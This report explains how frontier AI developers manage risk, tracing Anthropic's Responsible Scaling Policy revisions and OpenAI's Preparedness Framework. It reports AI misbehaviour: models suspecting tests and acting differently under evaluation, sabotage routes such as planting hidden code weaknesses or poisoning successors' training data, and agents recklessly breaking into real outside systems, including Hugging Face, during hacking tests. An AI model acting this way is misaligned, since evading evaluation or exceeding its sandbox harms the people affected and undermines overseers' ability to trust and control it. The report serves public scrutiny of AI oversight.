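# How AI developers manage the risks of advanced models, and where their control ends when states use them

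## What a risk management process for advanced AI consists of

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong, judging how likely and how severe it would be, and reducing the risk until it is low enough to accept. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and makers of medical devices have long done this under public standards. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) have been writing their own safety frameworks, which are published documents on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from these models. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the company that makes the promise usually also runs the tests and makes the final decision.

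### The steps, and who takes them

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 and divides the process into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four and puts governance (who answers for what) at the centre. The order of work is much the same in both. A company identifies threats, estimates the risk, compares it with what is acceptable, adds safeguards, decides how to proceed, monitors and reports, and then starts again with the next substantially stronger model.

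A company's safety staff begin with threat models, often with advice from outside biologists or security experts. A threat model is a specific account of how a model could lead to a harm, including who acts, what steps they take, and what results. Here the term covers threats from a system, whereas in computer security it usually covers threats to one. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common threat models were help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, which could improve models faster than anyone can oversee them.

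The next step is evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations use fixed sets of questions or tasks. In others, known as red-teaming, people act as attackers and look for weak points. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and someone may later find a prompt that gets round the refusal. Testers therefore try to draw out everything the model can do by training a copy not to refuse, connecting it to tools and giving it more computing time. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

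The company then compares the results with its capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches Amazon's threshold for weapons, for example, if it could give a non-expert enough help, beyond what public sources offer, to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Tests do not always show whether a model has reached a threshold. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would provide meaningful help with biological weapons.

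A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. Engineers can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, or close the accounts of people who misuse it. Security staff protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. In the tests that the 2025 update describes, skilled attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

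The risk that remains after safeguards is called residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. At Amazon, the testing team reports a crossed threshold to the senior vice president for the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leadership makes the go/no-go decision. Executive officers decide at Microsoft, and the board or its risk committee decides at the Korean company Naver. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive has delegated the decision to the chief scientist. In aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but for AI, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for outsiders to validate a developer's acceptance of risk before release.

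Some developers support the decision with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers devised safety cases for mature technologies, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases are less useful when the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A safety case also cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model, although the most advanced models are often used this way first.

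After release, developers monitor how people use the model, collect incident reports, and repeat tests when new tools or further training make the model more capable. They publish part of what they have learned and sometimes share more with governments.

### Why the thresholds describe abilities and not probabilities

Other industries often state acceptable risk as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI safety frameworks typically contain no such figures.

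The main reason is that nobody can yet estimate the risk figures well. Rare and severe events involving AI have little or no accident record. To estimate the risk of an attack, a developer would have to know how many people want to carry it out, how skilled they are, how much the model helps at each step and how well society would cope. Measuring a model's performance on a test is far easier. Koessler and colleagues add that a company with a numerical limit on risk has a motive to produce low estimates. Capability tests leave less room for this, though a company can still test half-heartedly.

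A drawback of capability thresholds is that they track only one component of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that capabilities are the source of risk, and that the frameworks set no thresholds for the risk itself. Two models with the same biology score can pose very different risks if one is protected by filters and account checks and the other is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. Overlooking likelihood can make a threshold too strict when other obstacles would stop the attacker anyway. It can also leave the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons at quite different levels of risk, so that a company spends heavily on the smaller one. Without a stated maximum level of harm,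 a company will find it hard to show that its safeguards are enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework gives minimal detail on how the company determines severity and probability.

Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, uses that figure to help choose its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on those thresholds in day-to-day decisions. That seems right while estimates of risk are poor, but it depends on the initial decision about acceptable risk, which the frameworks mostly leave unstated.

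Researchers have meanwhile tried to make direct estimates of risk possible. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe risk modeling as mapping the causal paths from a hazard to a harm, then estimating each path's likelihood and severity. The most developed attempts model cyberattacks, and Ziosi and colleagues point to a set of nine such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes quantitative methods as a critical need.

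### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten low-skilled groups a year try to shut down a city's water supply by hacking, and that without help from AI each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is then about 1%. A developer finishes a model that, with no safeguards, would raise each group's chance to 0.5% and the yearly chance to about 5%. Filters, account checks and monitoring remove three quarters of that increase for each group, which lowers each group's chance to 0.2% and the yearly chance to about 2%. That 2% is the residual risk, and half of it would exist without the model. If a successful attack did $500 million of damage, the safeguards would cut the expected loss from $25 million a year to $10 million.

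If rivals had already released models that help the same groups enough to put the yearly chance at 4%, the new release would change that chance less, because an attacker blocked by its safeguards could use a rival's model.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Yearly chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| No AI help at all | 1% |
| New model only, without safeguards | 5% |
| New model only, with safeguards | 2% |
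| Rivals' models only | 4% |
| Rivals' models and the new model, without safeguards | 5% |
| Rivals' models and the new model, with safeguards | 4.1% |

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models already cause. In this example, the new model adds 0.1 percentage points with safeguards and one point without them. Suppose the company allows a release to add at most one point. If rivals had no models available, the new model would need its safeguards to stay within that limit, but once rivals have released theirs, it can stay within the limit without safeguards.

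Some real frameworks contain provisions that work this way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes clauses that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker protection. The argument for these clauses is that safeguards achieve less when rivals' models already pose the risk. In the example, safeguards that would have cut the yearly chance by three percentage points now cut it by only 0.9, with the same burden on the developer and its customers. But the rivals' 4% can build up gradually. Six releases that each add half a point take the yearly chance from 1% to 4%, and no developer has to report an increase of more than half a point. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

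A figure for marginal risk therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline, and developers use several. GovAI lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model among the possible baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed the frameworks and found that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A comparison made at release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises this problem for open-weight models in particular, because users can remove the developer's protections through further training.

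### Frameworks, usage policies and system cards

Two other documents are easy to confuse with a safety framework. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A system card is the developer's report on a particular model's tests, abilities and safeguards, published with the model. If a police force wanted to use a model to identify protesters in photographs, the capability thresholds in a typical safety framework would not apply, because the task needs no dangerous new ability. The usage policy may forbid it, in which case the developer can refuse the request or close the account. The system card would help an outsider only if the developer had tested for that use and published the result.

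This division follows from the frameworks' purpose. Anthropic (2023) introduced the first framework and limited it to catastrophic risks, in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation, either through misuse or by acting on its own against its designers' intent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, likewise describes the frameworks as covering a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks, with broader company policies covering the rest. Fraud, fake intimate images and discriminatory answers belong mostly to those broader policies. These harms happen often enough for a developer to learn from cases and adjust. The argument for fixing thresholds in advance is that, with a pandemic, there may be no second case to learn from. The frameworks of Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA, however, also cover unlawful discrimination. But Bengio and colleagues note that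 developers' frameworks put less emphasis on some other harms, such as unlawful surveillance.

### The origin of if-then commitments

METR, then named ARC Evals, set out the idea behind the frameworks in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It said that a developer should state which abilities its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or strengthening its models until the protections improve. Its main example was a model that could guide would-be terrorists through biology protocols. The developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get such help, and that nobody could steal the weights to escape the restrictions. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. A developer that could not prevent the theft would secure the weights as far as possible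 and build no further models with that ability until its security was good enough.

An "if-then commitment" requires certain protections to be in place if a model has a specified capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that the approach is appealing because people who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree on what they would do if it arrived. METR made the same argument, on the condition that the evaluations were accurate enough, and acknowledged two weaknesses. The science of such tests was very new, and cautious developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. In the second case, METR suggested that, as an exception, a developer could continue if others' progress made the risk unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling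 was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, and OpenAI followed later that year. Google DeepMind published its policy in 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. The number of published policies more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR found nine elements that recur across those twelve policies.

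| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out full capabilities | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |

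All twelve companies promise safeguards, some form of oversight and future revisions. Fewer make commitments that could require them to give up a product. Full testing is the rarest element, but it matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a poorly tested model can appear to stay below any threshold. The counts also include any framework that mentions a topic, however weak its commitment. Microsoft and NVIDIA are both among the eight, for example, but Microsoft's framework commits the company to "pause development and deployment" when it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, while NVIDIA's refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

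## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if its protections fell behind its models' abilities, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Its current rules rely mostly on disclosure. The company publishes its own risk estimates, outsiders review some of them, and its remaining commitment to slow down depends on what competitors do. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for its strictest precautions, which gives some early evidence of how the new rules work under pressure.

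### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

The first version of the policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired levels of capability with required protections. Anthropic modeled them on laboratory biosafety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. That commitment survived several revisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

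The revisions did loosen the details. Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. Anthropic (2026) also lists its lapses from the first year in a public log of policy changes. It finished one round of tests three days late and left basic prompting techniques out of some tests. In one domain, it did not design its tests to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. The company judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. Version 2.1, of March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time the company had models at the level below.

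In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution against the model helping people with biological weapons. The main protections are classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. Anthropic also vets the users it exempts from this screening, pays outsiders to find ways around it, and guards the model weights against theft. Earlier that month, version 2.2 of the policy had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for defeating the classifiers was more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee.

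By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's first threshold for automating AI research, set at the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out now took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3 of the policy, a complete rewrite.

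### The argument for dropping the promise, and the objections

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats pausing development as a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on all developers' models together. If one developer pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

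The strength of the argument depends on how much the careful developer's own progress drives everyone else's. Stopping achieves little if rivals would reach the same abilities at the same time anyway, but it slows them too if they are partly chasing the leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks the influence that comes with leading is worth it because other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. His evidence is largely his experience of recruiting. He writes that when several candidates told a rival they had turned it down because of one of Anthropic's practices, the rival almost always became much more interested in that practice. Nobody has measured this effect against the acceleration, and Anthropic has a commercial interest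 in the answer.

METR's 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue because of its rivals only as an exception. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy allows this under its ordinary rules. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

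Critics said that Anthropic had broken its word. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 case for if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, had pressed for the rewrite and defended it. He replied, in essence, that the policy had always been open to revision and that the company should correct a rule it had come to think harmful. That answers the charge that Anthropic broke its own procedures, but it is a weaker answer to people who took the promise at face value, because commitments are made in advance so that they hold when keeping them becomes difficult.

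The dispute returned in the autumn. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists the abandonment of unilateral commitments among several signs that Anthropic was not living up to its public image. Amodei replied that the changes gave the company necessary flexibility, and he listed things it had done for safety despite the harm to its business. For example, it had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He also cited biology filters so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and the company's clash with the Pentagon over military use. These examples count against the idea that Anthropic will never give up revenue for safety. But they don't answer Calvin's complaint that it had stopped binding itself in advance,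 because the company made each of these choices at the time.

### The four thresholds

Anthropic revised version 3 of the policy four times between April and July 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy names four thresholds. For each one, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

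| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** a model can replace the few specialists able to develop them | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
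| **Misalignment in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on models that could plausibly carry out sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| **Automated research:** models replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress | Research into stronger security, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users, nor insiders, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

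Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendations on known weapons and misalignment, but does not guarantee that it will. On automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead other companies in reducing risk. Its recommendations for that threshold include controls strong enough to stop the chief executive from getting round the company's internal rules on use, and security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's commitment on automated research is therefore its weakest relative to what it thinks safety requires, even though it regards such research as a possible source of all the other dangers.

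Version 3 also calls for "a strong argument" where earlier versions listed specific controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for abilities that do not exist yet. It admits that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments. Cyberattacks do not have their own row in the policy's table. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls that omission odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

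### What "double the rate of progress" means

The threshold for automated research has caused the most trouble. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise predict, and also twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of this doubling, so that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

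The policy includes a worked example of the doubling. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and that better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. The two gains multiply:

3 × 3 = 9

Anthropic calls this a ninefold "effective scaleup". Growth compounds, so two such years give 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate of progress fits two normal years into one, which raises the yearly figure from 9 to 81, not 18. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. Researchers might write code twice as fast and still wait for the same computers to finish their experiments.

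The company has had to clarify this threshold twice. Version 3.1, in April 2026, specified that the doubling refers to the pace of progress in the models' overall capabilities, not to staff productivity. Version 3.4 addressed the case in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, yearly gains might have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI tools but stayed at ninefold with them. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because overall progress has not sped up and may not do so later. This reading is defensible for a threshold that Anthropic means as a sign of runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research without the threshold being crossed.

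In May, version 3.3 had redefined the threshold for novel weapons, basing it on the scarcity of experts. Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to the same weapons.

### Who decides, and who checks

Version 3 relies mainly on two kinds of document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. Anthropic describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for defeating its own weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to work at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared the two on its biological weapons filters and declared the goal complete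 on 6 October.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its models as a whole. Unlike a system card, the report estimates the residual risk and considers whether the benefits justify it. It includes models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

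The company's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide what to do about development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve a decision to go ahead only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in it. Version 3.2 also gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when that report appeared.

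Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers then see almost the full report. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. At least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted report. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance received it.

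An appendix contains what remains of the promise to pause. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay development and deployment until it has. If a competitor adopts a markedly better individual safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

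Neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. To apply either promise, Anthropic must also judge its rivals' progress and safety, about which it often knows little. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 made explicit that it is free to do so.

### What the Risk Reports found

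Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new rules, focused on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that continuing its work would do society more good than harm.

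In its case on sabotage, Anthropic first gave reasons to expect that the model had no dangerous goals, based on its experience with earlier models and their training. It then reported that tests of the model's behaviour had found none, and argued that the model was not capable enough to have distorted those tests. It added that the model could do little complicated reasoning without writing it down where staff could read it. Finally, the company examined eight ways the model might commit sabotage, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of its successors.

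METR, which had reviewed a pilot version of such a report in 2025, examined the section on automated research and had access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but a Risk Report is meant to show other people why the company believes it.

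The second report came out on 14 August and described the situation as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, its strongest public model at the time. Staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic had become less sure how far its models were from automating research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

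In the August report, Anthropic also admitted that it had missed a gap in its safeguards when it wrote the February one. For eleven months it had run conversations with its contractors, 133 million exchanges, without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company now took a less favourable view of the risk at that time. Its published estimate had been wrong about a safeguard that it controlled and could have checked. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this, and Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of Risk Reports, changed his mind because the company revealed so much in them that it did not have to.

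Outside reviews of the August report appeared in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. Mowshowitz summarized their verdict as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. On automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then.

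### Crossing the research threshold

METR had based that view on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the main evidence included scores from three internal models, all better than any public model. The scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. More computing power did not account for the change, and METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research explained about 80% of it.

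Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The second reason has some force, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger METR was measuring. But the company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything important about this threshold.

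Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic came to a similar position within days. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had done so. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing's explanation that the decision rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had written, though with uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses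 a single model and the filing concerns where the research is going.

The policy now requires outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says no released model does. The promises about competitors apply slightly more broadly, because they also cover the case where the company is about to develop such a model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop training or deploying a model that crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, if a model crosses the threshold, the company takes the measures in its own plan, some of which it had started or finished earlier, and delays only if one of the conditions about competitors holds.

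### Models that suspect a test

All these assessments rest partly on tests of how models behave, but models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's own testers found that Mythos 5.2 raised this possibility more often than other recent Claude models, and the company acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

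A hypothetical example shows how much this could weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose testers believe there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that their test would expose the tendency 80% of the time if the model believed the situation was real. If the model passes, their estimate should fall from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that a model with the tendency suspects a test in 96% of cases and behaves well whenever it does. The test then exposes the tendency only about 3% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.7%. This is the worst case, because a model can consider that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, and the 96% figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

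Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models' awareness of being tested is more common than the company believes, but argues that such awareness only partly undermines the tests. Mowshowitz objects that the tests fail worst where they matter most, because a model with dangerous aims has the most reason to behave well under observation. That seems right, so evidence from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, should count for more. The value of that evidence, however, depends on how well ordinary use is monitored.

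Events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on the monitoring. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It classed the behaviour as misaligned but found no attempt to hide it. Calvin notes that the company had earlier told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration, but later retreated from that position. The UK institute reported another case from its own testing.

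Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months, as the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to the company. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic relied on monitoring to catch serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz replied that the company had not noticed these incidents until another company's failure prompted it to look.

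In these incidents, models did harm because they thought they were in a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well for that reason. A model that routinely suspects a test may therefore be less careful in real situations that look artificial. When a model does something alarming in a test, its developer also cannot be sure that it would do the same outside the test.

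### Slowing down without a rule

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The same month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to employees', that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first proposal and has begun working with such evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that their access has fallen short of what Anthropic promised because the company also has trade secrets to protect.

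In the second essay, of 30 November, Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that its benefits are large, and he believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes developers can make the technology safe, or of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. Amodei wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier development, and speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

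Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that no competitor had agreed to match it. Anthropic had declined in February to promise unilateral steps of this kind.

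Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI will advance, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The estimate is probably so low partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

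## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's framework still requires the company to halt development if a model reaches the highest capability level, until it has specified adequate protections. Anthropic gave up this kind of rule in February 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because of that level. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Those models were below the highest level, and OpenAI did not notice the break-in while it was happening.

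### The risks that OpenAI tracks

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised its plan to test models at every doubling of computing power, when Anthropic promised tests only at every fourfold increase. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, specifies no testing interval. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

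OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale defined above.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

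The framework's three "Tracked Categories" are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first version also covered persuasion, which OpenAI now handles instead through rules on how people may use its products.

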